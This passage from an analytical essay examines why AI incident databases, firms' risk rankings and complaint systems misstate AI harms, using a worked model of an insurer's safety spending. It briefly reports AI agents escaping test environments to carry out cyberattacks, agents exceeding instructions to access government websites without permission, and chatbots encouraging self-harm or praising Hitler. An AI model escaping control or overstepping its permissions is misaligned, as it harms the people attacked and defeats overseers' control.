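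The gap depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of cases of damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned no corresponding risk in its filings before or afterwards.

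Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose risks to themselves but leave out many risks to other people. Their method favored the companies, because a general sentence about AI could count as covering an incident. Even if a warning about any AI harm had counted, 26% of incidents would still have had no match. The result covers only disclosures to investors, though, and companies may be addressing risks that they don't mention in their filings.

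### How a harm becomes a record

Before a harm enters a news-based database, someone must know that AI was involved and tell a journalist, a court or the database itself, unless one of the few laws requiring incident reports applies. A news outlet must then decide to cover the story, and an editor or a language model must find it and accept it as an AI incident.

Some harms pass these filters easily, such as the posts that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published on the social network X on 8 July 2025. Shortly after xAI had relaxed its safeguards, Grok made antisemitic statements and praised Hitler. Everyone could see that a chatbot had written the posts. Users spread screenshots within hours, so no injured person had to come forward, and a famous company's chatbot praising Hitler was certain to make the news. xAI deleted the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

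Suppose employers use a slightly biased program to choose which job applicants to interview. It assesses 50,000 equally qualified people from each of two groups and selects 20% of the first group but only 18% of the second, so the second group gets 1,000 fewer interviews. All 41,000 rejected applicants in the second group receive the same email, and for any one of them the chance that the bias caused the rejection is about 2.4%.

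A job applicant may not know that software read her application. Even if she does, she cannot compare her group's results with another group's, because only the employer or the software's maker has the figures. She has little reason to complain, and a journalist would have little to report beyond one rejection. Discrimination of this kind would probably enter the record only if a researcher, regulator or court obtained the data, and even then the database might count it as one incident.

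The filters can therefore make the rarer of two risks look more common. Suppose every chatbot outburst enters a database, but only one in 500 biased screening programs does. If the database lists ten outbursts and two biased programs, the actual totals would be ten outbursts and about 1,000 biased programs.

Each stage also distorts the record in its own way. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all through English-language reports. One frequent contributor described ending the search for articles about an incident when the coverage offered nothing new or time ran out, so the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide even to how much attention it received. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that workers who use AI without permission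 have a reason to hide their mistakes.

Incident records lack some victims' own accounts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use, times the rate of harm per use, times the chance that a harm is recorded. If use grew by 30% and the chance of recording a harm by 20%, the count would rise by 56% even if the rate of harm per use stayed the same. That is almost exactly the increase in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025.

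*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI leads to more reports of harm, but that individual failures may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much stronger. The OECD has noted that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, which could happen just because journalists are writing more about AI.

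Shares by type of harm have the same weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell. That fall may mean systems became more reliable, but it would also happen if these failures stayed as common while fraud grew.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and use separately. If harm grows faster than use, each use is becoming more dangerous, but if use grows faster, safeguards may be working even though the number of victims is rising. The researchers advise analysts to give no answer where the evidence is too weak to estimate either.

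Researchers tried a method of estimating how many conversations the entries in the AI Incident Database represent. They applied it to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimated that these represented two conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

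Most of that jump probably comes from three entries that each described many cases, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Six of the other entries concerned individual people, and three reported safety tests. A company's decision to publish a statistic can therefore change the estimate far more than a change in its chatbot's behaviour does. The individual cases still show that the harm is real and how it can happen.

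### Rare disasters and slow harms

Incident counts are a weak test of the specialists' fear of catastrophe. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over about five years if nobody adds safeguards, or about 4.7% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If the true risk had been that high for a decade, there would still have been a 62% chance of no catastrophe, compared with 99% if the risk had been only 0.1% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and the evidence is weaker still because the systems of ten years ago were far less capable than today's.

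Near misses are more informative. According to one of the OECD's December entries, the European Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies said that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. This shows that a loss of control can happen in practice. But to estimate how often a loss of control would end in disaster, researchers would also need to know how many times agents ran without escaping and what stopped those that escaped.

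Slow harms may never produce an event for anyone to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* notes that both of its source databases define an incident as a single event, and that one of them, AIAAIC, also requires the event to be "sudden". A gradual fall in what illustrators can charge does not fit that definition, although a lawsuit over a copied picture does. Similarly, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that its figures probably understate children's growing dependence on chatbots.

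The harms that firms rank low are also scarce in incident records, partly because they can occur without a distinct event to report. Only five of the 148 entries from the summer fall under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One is an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted process for choosing whom to lay off disproportionately selected people on protected leave. But when a company stops hiring junior staff because AI now does their work, nobody is dismissed and journalists have no obvious incident to cover. Similarly, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident that did more than negligible direct damage to the environment, but a data centre's electricity use builds up over years of normal operation. Employment statistics and electricity records are better sources on these two harms, although researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

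## How a risk ranking becomes a safety budget

Even a firm that knew of every harm in the incident databases would have to decide how much to spend on preventing each one. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of this kind of decision in 2002, for companies protecting their data from attack. If we add to the model the share of each harm that the firm pays for, we can see how a company can spend sensibly in its own interest and still rank risks in the wrong order for everyone else.

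### The model step by step

Suppose that, without new safeguards, a failure has a probability p₀ of happening in the coming year. If the firm spends x million dollars on preventing it, the probability falls to

p = p₀ × e^(−kx)

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how effectively spending reduces risk. With k = 1, each extra $1 million removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so the first million removes more risk than the second.

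Let H be the total harm if the failure happens, in millions of dollars, whoever suffers it. This is often the hardest number to find, because someone has to put a price on, for example, months without medical care. The firm bears a fraction s of the harm, its cost share. A firm that cares only about money chooses x to make the sum of its expected loss and its spending as small as possible:

s × p × H + x

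An extra dollar of prevention reduces the firm's expected loss by k × s × p × H dollars. The firm keeps spending while this is more than one dollar and stops when it equals one, which gives

x = ln(k × p₀ × s × H) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k × p₀ × s × H is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves the firm no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. Someone who counted everybody's losses equally would use the same formula with s = 1.

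A person who ranks risks may be answering any of the three questions, and each corresponds to a different quantity in the model. The expected harm, p₀ × H, measures how bad the risk is. Multiplying it by s gives how much the risk matters to the firm, and multiplying that by k gives what the firm gains from the first dollar it spends.

### An insurer with two risks

In this invented example, an insurer uses AI to review requests for care. Thieves could copy its patient records, or a software fault could lead the insurer to wrongly refuse care to many patients. Each failure has a 20% chance (p₀ = 0.2), and money works equally well against both (k = 1). The other figures, except the cost share, are in millions of dollars.

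| | Data breach | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if it happens (H) | 50 | 100 |
| Insurer's cost share (s) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm with no spending | 10 | 20 |
| Insurer's spending | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Expected harm after that spending | 1.25 | 10 |
| Ideal spending for society | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Expected harm after ideal spending | 1 | 1 |

The insurer spends three times as much on the breach as on the denials, although society would spend more on the denials. The budget looks balanced to the insurer because another dollar spent on either risk would save the company exactly one dollar. But once everyone's losses count, another dollar spent on denials would avert about $10 of harm, compared with $1.25 for the breach.

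The harm comes partly from how the insurer ranks the risks and partly from how little it spends. Its budget is $2.77 million. If it divided that sum in the way best for society, with $1.04 million for the breach and $1.73 million for the denials, total expected harm would fall from $11.25 million to $7.07 million. Raising the budget to the ideal $5.30 million would reduce it to $2 million.

The insurer has a financial reason to refuse the ideal spending on denials, which would cost it an extra $2.30 million and save it only $0.9 million, while patients and their families would gain $8.1 million. Its ranking of risks would match society's only if it bore more than 40% of the cost of denials, because denials would then cost it more than the $40 million it would lose from a breach.

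The reversal also occurs with a power curve, which flattens out sooner than the exponential one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a power curve to model how safety training reduces accidents. With one simple curve of that type, p = p₀/(1 + x), the sums change, but the insurer would still spend more on the breach ($1.83 million) than on denials ($0.41 million), and society would still want more spent on denials ($3.47 million) than on the breach ($2.16 million).

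Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm's best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect without new protection, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains. The exponential model has the same ceiling, and the insurer's spending comes to 26% of its own expected loss for the breach and 35% for denials. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) later added harm to outsiders and showed that it raises the best budget for society by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. For the denials, this upper limit is $6.6 million, nearly three times the extra spending that is worthwhile.

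Preventing breaches may require more money than these models imply, because thieves respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose a strategy too, and finds that a rational defender may spend as much as the whole potential loss. A better model of theft could therefore move the breach back above the denials in society's ranking.

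A cost share of 0.8 for breaches may also be too high. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) warned that companies may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because some of the harm from attacks falls on others.

### Ignorance and incentive

A firm may neglect a risk because it underestimates the danger or because it would bear little of the cost. Suppose the insurer believes the chance of the software fault is 10% when it is actually 20%. It would then calculate that the first dollar spent on prevention saves it exactly one dollar, so it spends nothing. The table shows the effect of correcting its belief, raising its cost share from 0.1 to 0.5, or doing both.

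| Change | Insurer's spending on denials ($m) | True expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Correct the belief | 0.69 | 10 |
| Raise the cost share to 0.5 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Do both | 2.30 | 2 |

Raising the cost share increases spending more here because the share rises fivefold while the believed risk only doubles. The belief would matter more if the insurer thought the chance was 1%. Raising its cost share to 0.5 would then still lead it to spend nothing, because it would see too little danger to act. Correcting the belief alone would again lead it to spend $0.69 million. But if its cost share were 0.05 or less, the insurer would spend nothing even if it knew the true risk.

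Spending alone cannot show whether a firm underestimates a risk or bears too little of its cost. The formula multiplies the believed probability by the cost share, so a firm that bears the full cost but thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size spends the same as one that knows the risk and bears a tenth of the cost. Evidence of what managers knew can distinguish the two cases, as it does for the executives who expected AI to worsen unemployment but were reluctant to pay more for displaced workers.

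Complaints and consumer panels mainly give a firm information about how often something goes wrong or how much harm it does. Liability mainly shifts the cost of harm onto the firm. Mandatory incident reporting can do both, depending on who reads the reports. The firm and its regulator may learn from a confidential report, while a published one may also drive away customers.

Information that reaches outsiders can raise a firm's cost share directly. Suppose the insurer pays 40% of the cost of every wrongful denial that patients trace to its software, but they trace only one in four. Its cost share is then 0.1. If patients could trace them all, the share would be 0.4 and the insurer would spend $2.08 million, as much as it spends on the breach, so such a firm has a reason to conceal the problem.

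### How other people's rankings enter the cost share

Customers, clients, investors, staff and governments can all make a harm more expensive for a firm. In the model, a purely profit-seeking firm responds to a group's ranking only to the extent that the group can impose a cost or offer a reward. For example, a relative who pays for a patient's care but has no contract with the insurer may rank wrongful denials first yet add nothing to the insurer's cost share.

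Customers have influence because they can leave, but the firm responds most to those close to leaving. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) analyses a monopoly that chooses both its product's quality and its price. If the firm improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to a wavering buyer, or she will leave. The price then does not reflect how much the improvement is worth to buyers who would have stayed anyway.

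Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members who all pay the same premium. Nine hundred of them would pay $100 more a year for careful review of denials. The other 100 are healthy, are thinking of changing insurer, and would pay only $20 more. If the insurer wants to keep everyone, it can raise the premium by at most $20, which brings in $20,000 a year. If careful review costs $50,000 a year, the insurer won't fund it, even though it is worth $92,000 a year to the members.

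The error can be in the opposite direction if the members most likely to leave are also the most worried about safety. Either way, Spence argues, a regulator needs to know the average value that all buyers put on quality. A representative survey of members could help estimate that average, which can't be worked out from sales data. Even a perfect survey of buyers would leave out people who are affected but buy nothing.

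Business clients can influence a supplier's safety spending more than individual customers can, because one client may account for a large part of the supplier's sales and can write its demands into a contract. But clients press for protection from their own losses. A bank that buys an AI agent will insist that the agent keep account details secure, and has less reason to ask whether it will put the bank's junior staff out of work.

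Investors mostly share the firm's incentives, since harm to others doesn't reduce profits unless the firm has to pay for it. Investors who own shares across the whole market are partly an exception, because harm caused by one company may lower the value of others. This might help explain why investors in Just Capital's polls wanted more safety spending than executives did. But companies rarely report AI incidents to investors, who can react only to what they know.

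The law can raise a firm's cost share through fines and damages, but damages do so only to the extent that injured people can discover, prove and collect what the firm owes them. A legal minimum standard can require spending regardless of the cost share. For example, if a physician must review every denial, the insurer has to pay for that review.

### What IBM's agent builders put first

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how people inside one company make these choices. It draws on interviews with 35 IBM employees who build AI agents for users and had all worked on reducing the risks. Before the interview, each participant rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then picked five relevant risks at random and asked the participant to rank them and explain the order. They also asked what got in the way of dealing with risks.

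| What participants mentioned | Number (of 35) | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Raises the firm's loss |
| User adoption | 13 | Raises the firm's loss |
| Failures in live use | 12 | Raises the harm and the firm's loss |
| Regulatory compliance | 11 | Raises the firm's loss |
| Clients' concerns or business aims | 9 | Raises or lowers the firm's loss |
| Confidence in the existing system | 14 | Lowers the believed probability |
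| Engineering cost of safeguards | 22 | Makes each dollar less effective |
| Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 | Outside the model |
| Safeguards that make the agent less useful | 12 | Adds a cost beyond the spending itself |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Limits the budget |
| Time pressure | 9 | Limits the budget |

These numbers count the people who brought up each subject and don't measure how much weight they gave it. Still, most reasons for taking a risk more seriously concerned the product or the business. Harm to other people could count when it was also a problem for the firm. One participant, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, would not tolerate errors because they could break regulations and cost users heavily. Another prioritized the risk of personal data leaks because clients always worried about sharing details such as ID numbers.

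Lee and colleagues conclude that participants paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and threats to privacy. This is convincing for jobs but less so for privacy, since 14 participants raised leaks of intellectual property or personal information. The ranking exercise cannot settle the matter because it included only risks that participants had already called relevant. Participants had to weigh an inaccurate answer against a lost job only if they had already accepted both as risks of their product.

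The basic model leaves out a cost behind the complaint that safeguards make agents less useful. Giving an agent fewer tools or requiring a person to approve each step can make it safer, but may also remove what customers are paying for. Suppose every dollar the insurer spends on prevention also costs it a dollar in lost business. It would then cut its spending on preventing the breach from $2.08 million to $1.39 million and spend nothing on preventing denials. If the lost business reflects a real loss to customers, the ideal amount for society to spend on preventing denials also falls, from $3.00 million to $2.30 million.

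The model also treats a company as one decision-maker, whereas 15 of the participants described risks that seemed to be someone else's responsibility. One participant's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that had built the tool did not make fixing it a priority. The team able to prevent a failure can bear almost none of its cost, even when the company bears nearly all of it. Charging the company more will not help much unless the company passes the cost on to that team or orders the team to act.

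All the participants worked at one company and had experience addressing risks, so they were probably more aware of risks than most people who build agents. The three researchers who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, though they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company. The study is good evidence of how such reasoning works but weak evidence of how common each reason is across the industry.

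### When staff keep quiet

Employees can tell managers about a risk, and they can make it harder to ignore by resigning or going public. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and went public in October 2026. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, and he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI developers should adopt safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

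*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing their shares in the company.

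The 82% figure covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let a colleague exaggerate what a product could do would count the same as someone who hid a dangerous flaw. It suggests that silence is common, but not that four in five AI workers know of a danger their employer has neglected.

Other evidence supports the reasons workers gave. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees of leading developers. Many did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. One expected to face subtle consequences rather than dismissal for using it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one company's framework lets any employee raise concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

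The fear of losing shares also has a precedent. The technology news site The Information reports that OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public in 2024. The same report describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

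Some people who speak out now do so anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, selected 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. This one-year total exceeds the number of named cases the group had documented in almost a decade, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. Because AIWI chose which cases to include, they don't show how often insiders see a problem. AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University on what stops staff at six leading AI companies from speaking up, and plans to publish the results. This should give a more direct answer than a survey of AI workers in general.

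A firm can underestimate a risk when employees who know better stay silent. In the insurer's case, suppose managers believe the chance of a fault is 10%, but a nurse knows it is 20%. Convincing them could raise the budget for denials from nothing to $0.69 million, which would halve the expected harm. Most of the worthwhile work would still be left undone, because the insurer would still not have to pay for the patients' losses. Disclosure to the public or a regulator could change that too.

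### Competition between firms

Competition can push a firm to be more careful, because an accident costs it money that its rivals don't lose. Tsoy models several competing firms that use one provider's language model. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates fees with the firms. Each firm can then pay for extra training of its own before deciding how much to sell.

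In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can serve customers more cheaply and win business from other agencies. Part of its gain is their loss, so the industry gains less than the agency does. But the provider may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm and its fees capture only part of that benefit.

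This result is encouraging for errors that hurt the deploying firm, but the firms in the model count only the safety costs they bear themselves, such as fines and damage to their reputation. Competition gives an insurer a stronger reason to act on the tenth of the harm from denials that it bears, but no direct reason to act on the rest. If denying care saves money, an insurer that denies more may even gain a competitive advantage.

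Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that further safety training does not make a model less useful, whereas a third of IBM's participants described safeguards that did. The firms in the analysis also do not race to launch first. The analysis therefore gives little reason to dismiss the concerns of the specialists in the Delphi study who ranked competitive races near the top for severity.

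In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement raises investment, but strict rules lower profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Earlier research on a market with one provider and one firm found that weak rules could make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this, so the effect may depend on how each model represents competition and the cost of safety.

### Risks that are cheap to fix

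Suppose somebody invents a check on denials that makes each dollar ten times as effective, so that k = 10. The insurer would spend only $0.30 million, less than half as much as before, yet expected harm would fall from $10 million to $1 million. With the old technology, reducing harm that far would take the ideal budget, but here the insurer does it with its cost share still at 0.1. Society would want $0.53 million spent on the better check, so a small spending gap would remain. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can thus achieve much of the harm reduction that a change in incentives would.

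IBM's participants tended to rank a risk lower when the fix was straightforward and higher when nobody yet understood how to deal with it. This could be reasonable if they meant to fix the easy risks quickly and save their discussions for the hard ones. But it would be a mistake to spend the next dollar this way, because a cheap and effective fix gives the best return. If a survey asked the same people for their "top risks", their answers would include the difficult ones and could leave out those where money would do the most good.

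### Firms that care about more than profit

Managers may also care about harm for its own sake. If the insurer valued each dollar of other people's losses at 20 cents of its own, its effective cost share for denials would rise from 0.1 to 0.28. It would spend $1.72 million instead of $0.69 million, and expected harm would fall to about $3.6 million. Moderate concern for others could therefore make a large difference, provided managers still act on it when under pressure to cut costs.

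Some AI developers have delayed work on safety grounds. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model did not meet the company's safety standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model to allow for more security.

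Such delays show that a company will give up some revenue, but not why. OpenAI's delay came after its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed US government websites without permission. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same decision. Spending on a harm that outsiders could never trace to the company would be better evidence of concern for others, though outsiders would seldom hear about that spending either.

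### When the firm knows more than the public

Outsiders' rankings can be a poor guide to spending when the firm has better information. Suppose tests show that the chance of wrongful denials is 2%, while patients think it is 20%. Society's best budget would then be $0.69 million, the same amount an insurer with a cost share of 0.1 spends when the chance is 20%. Sensible spending on a small risk would therefore look to an outsider like neglect of a large one. If patients' fears pushed the insurer to spend $3.00 million, most of the extra money would be wasted.

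The risks a firm knows about privately can also be worse than the public imagines. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Outsiders cannot rank the dangers of a model they have never seen, and customers cannot punish a company for a risk they do not know about.

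The sources' accounts do not establish how dangerous the models are, because employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and executives may have information that these employees lack. To resolve the disagreement, someone independent would have to examine the models and the companies' own test results and be free to publish an estimate of the risk, while polling the public more often would not resolve it.

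## Complaints from people affected by AI

Complaints are among the cheapest ways for a firm to learn that its AI is harming people. But few people complain when they suffer a loss, and complaint records seldom show whether AI played a part.

### From a harm to a budget

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software wrongly freezes a customer's account. She notices when her card stops working, but the bank's letter mentions only a security review, so she may not realise software made the decision. If the bank doesn't help, she has to find an agency that will, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of lending and banking. To file a complaint, she chooses a product and an issue from the agency's lists. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the bank, which normally has 15 days to answer, and adds it to a public database.

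When a customer complains that her account is frozen, the bank might unfreeze it without asking why the software froze it. The bank will spend money on the software only if someone notices that many complaints have the same cause and can persuade whoever controls the budget. Customer care hears these complaints first but is seldom in charge of AI governance.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by a firm can leave, which he called **exit**, or complain, which he called **voice**. When people leave, the firm loses money but isn't told what went wrong. A complaint can explain the problem, but the firm can ignore it more easily if the person complaining can't leave.

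A bank's customer can complain or take her business elsewhere. A job applicant rejected by software can only complain, because she did not choose the software and has no purchases to withdraw. People with errors in their credit files are in a similar position, since lenders choose the credit bureau and buy the files from it. A lack of alternatives may also lead to more complaints. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, cites research on tweets to US airlines that supports the prediction that people complain more in concentrated markets.

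### What complaint records show about AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) receives complaints about chatbots. The technology news site Gizmodo obtained some about ChatGPT through a freedom of information request soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Its article *This Was Trauma by Simulation* describes users who linked the chatbot to mental illness. FedScoop, which covers government technology, found a wider range of complaints in the FTC's records, including ones about usage limits, missing customer support and a conversation one complainant had with ChatGPT after their son's funeral.

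AI is easy to identify in these complaints because people name the chatbot, though some confused cryptocurrency services with xAI. The complaints come mostly from users, so they probably contain little about software that a company runs internally. The FTC told FedScoop that consumers' reports help it direct its investigations, but it did not say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI service.

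The CFPB's records are much larger and less specific. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 and 352,400 in 2019. Credit reporting, which people cannot opt out of, accounts for 88% of them. The report sorts complaints into 14 product types, none of them AI. Anyone looking for harm from lending software would have to search the text of the complaints, and would still miss people who did not know that software had been used to assess them.

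The CFPB does discuss AI as a tool for making complaints. It says the increase coincided with language models and AI agents, which help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and false submissions. Its figures give this explanation limited support. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. Even if every suspicion was correct, these complaints would equal only about 14% of the year's increase. More fraud may have gone undetected, but people with real grievances also use chatbots to write complaints.

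European data protection authorities also receive complaints about AI. In March 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, with help from the privacy group noyb, complained to Norway's authority that when he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. His complaint relied on the duty to keep personal data accurate, which also covers a clerk's typing error, so counting complaints by legal ground would not separate AI cases from others.

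### What insurance appeals reveal and hide

When a patient appeals, the insurer has to reconsider its decision. Appeals also produce better figures than most complaints, because insurers report the numbers of both denials and appeals. The next table draws on two analyses by the health policy organisation KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Marketplace plans are policies people buy for themselves on the government's HealthCare.gov website, and their figures cover only care from providers in the plan's network.

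| | Marketplace plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Payment after care | Approval before care |
| Denials | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share that patients appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 34% | 80.7% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 denials | About 1 | About 93 |

The marketplace success rate is approximate. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of denials on appeal, but its published counts give 63%.

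A low appeal rate could mean most patients accept the insurer's reasons. Many marketplace denials probably don't merit an appeal, since a quarter of the stated reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. But many patients also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

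A high success rate is also hard to interpret, since patients may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. Medicare Advantage members did not appeal about 3.6 million denials in 2024. About 2.9 million of these were mistakes if they were wrong as often as the denials that patients appealed, or about 290,000 if they were wrong a tenth as often. Both estimates are consistent with the appeal figures.

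Appeals also give an insurer little financial reason to change its policy. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 requests worth $1,000 each, patients appeal 11.5% of them, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer pays $115,000 and keeps $885,000. If each appeal costs $500 to handle, the insurer is still $827,500 better off, unless a regulator fines it or members leave.

Newer data show that appeals often succeed outside Medicare as well. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers' Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans in 2025. Patients won about half of their appeals, and in some plans nine out of ten. KFF found that insurers denied 12% to 18% of standard requests for approval in these three types of plan in 2025, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026).

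None of these statistics separates denials that involved AI from the rest. KFF points out that the public knows little about the automated systems insurers use to process claims. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the reversal rates of software-assisted and purely human decisions. Federal regulators publish the marketplace data, but as of March 2026 they had not used it to oversee insurers.

### Whether publishing complaints changes behaviour

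The strongest evidence that publishing complaints matters comes from mortgages. In March 2013 the CFPB added mortgage complaints to its public database, with each bank's name and response. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Dou and Roh (2024) used data from 2011 to 2015 to test whether a bank lost more mortgage applications in counties where it had many complaints than in counties where it had few. They also compared banks within the same county, so that local conditions such as a recession would not distort the result.

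An increase of one standard deviation in published complaints, relative to the bank's lending in the county, was associated with 10.5% fewer applications and a 9.1% fall in their value. The fall began in 2014, the year after publication. Small business lending did not follow the same pattern, so general local trouble at those banks is a less likely explanation. The effect was stronger where borrowers had more lenders to choose from and where more residents had finished high school.

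Banks seem to have responded as well. After publication, those with unusually many complaints returned to normal levels faster. Dou and Roh also cite a CFPB official's account of banks that tied executives' bonuses to complaint handling, which links complaints to management priorities more directly than the statistics do. The fall in applications did not last. The researchers suggest this was because banks had improved, although borrowers may also have stopped paying attention.

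Competitors can use the information too. A study by Dou and three other researchers found that rivals approved more mortgages and opened more branches in places where banks listed in the CFPB's complaint database had drawn many complaints. The study's abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*. Li, a finance researcher at Boston College, found that publishing the complaints reduced racial differences in mortgage lending.

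These results may not carry over to people judged by AI. Publishing complaints reduced applications because borrowers could choose another lender. A rejected job applicant has no such choice, and the employer's customers may never hear of her complaint or care about it. Publishing it would help her mainly if a regulator or journalist took it up.

In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts, or "narratives", saying they were one-sided, unverified and needlessly harmful to companies' reputations. Dou and Roh's study is only weak evidence against this decision, because the CFPB began publishing narratives only in 2015, the last year of their data. The effect they found came mostly from the other information in the database, and the CFPB stopped publishing only the narratives and the charts.

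For complaints about AI, however, the narratives are the most useful part, because no product category identifies AI. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, writes that they helped him and other ProPublica reporters find larger problems. Researchers have also used them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analysed 687,241 narratives to measure how many people wrote with AI. Researchers can still study the old narratives, which the CFPB has moved to an online reading room, but they will find it much harder to detect new kinds of harm.

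### Who complains and who stays silent

Only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles disputes with companies, according to a survey cited in Grosz and Raval (2024), *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*. People harmed by AI may complain even less often, since they may not realize they were harmed, whereas fraud victims know they have lost money.

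Researchers need a list of everyone who was harmed to find out which victims don't complain. Raval, an economist at the FTC, had such lists for nine companies that law enforcement had pursued, and compared the neighbourhoods of the victims with those of the people who complained. In his model, complaints per victim are 61% lower in an area where all residents are Black than in one where none are, and 43% lower in an area where all residents are Hispanic than in one where none are.

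Lack of information does not seem to be the main reason, since the gap also appeared among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and so had good reason to find out where to complain. Raval thinks lower social trust is a likelier cause, although he had no direct measure of the victims' trust.

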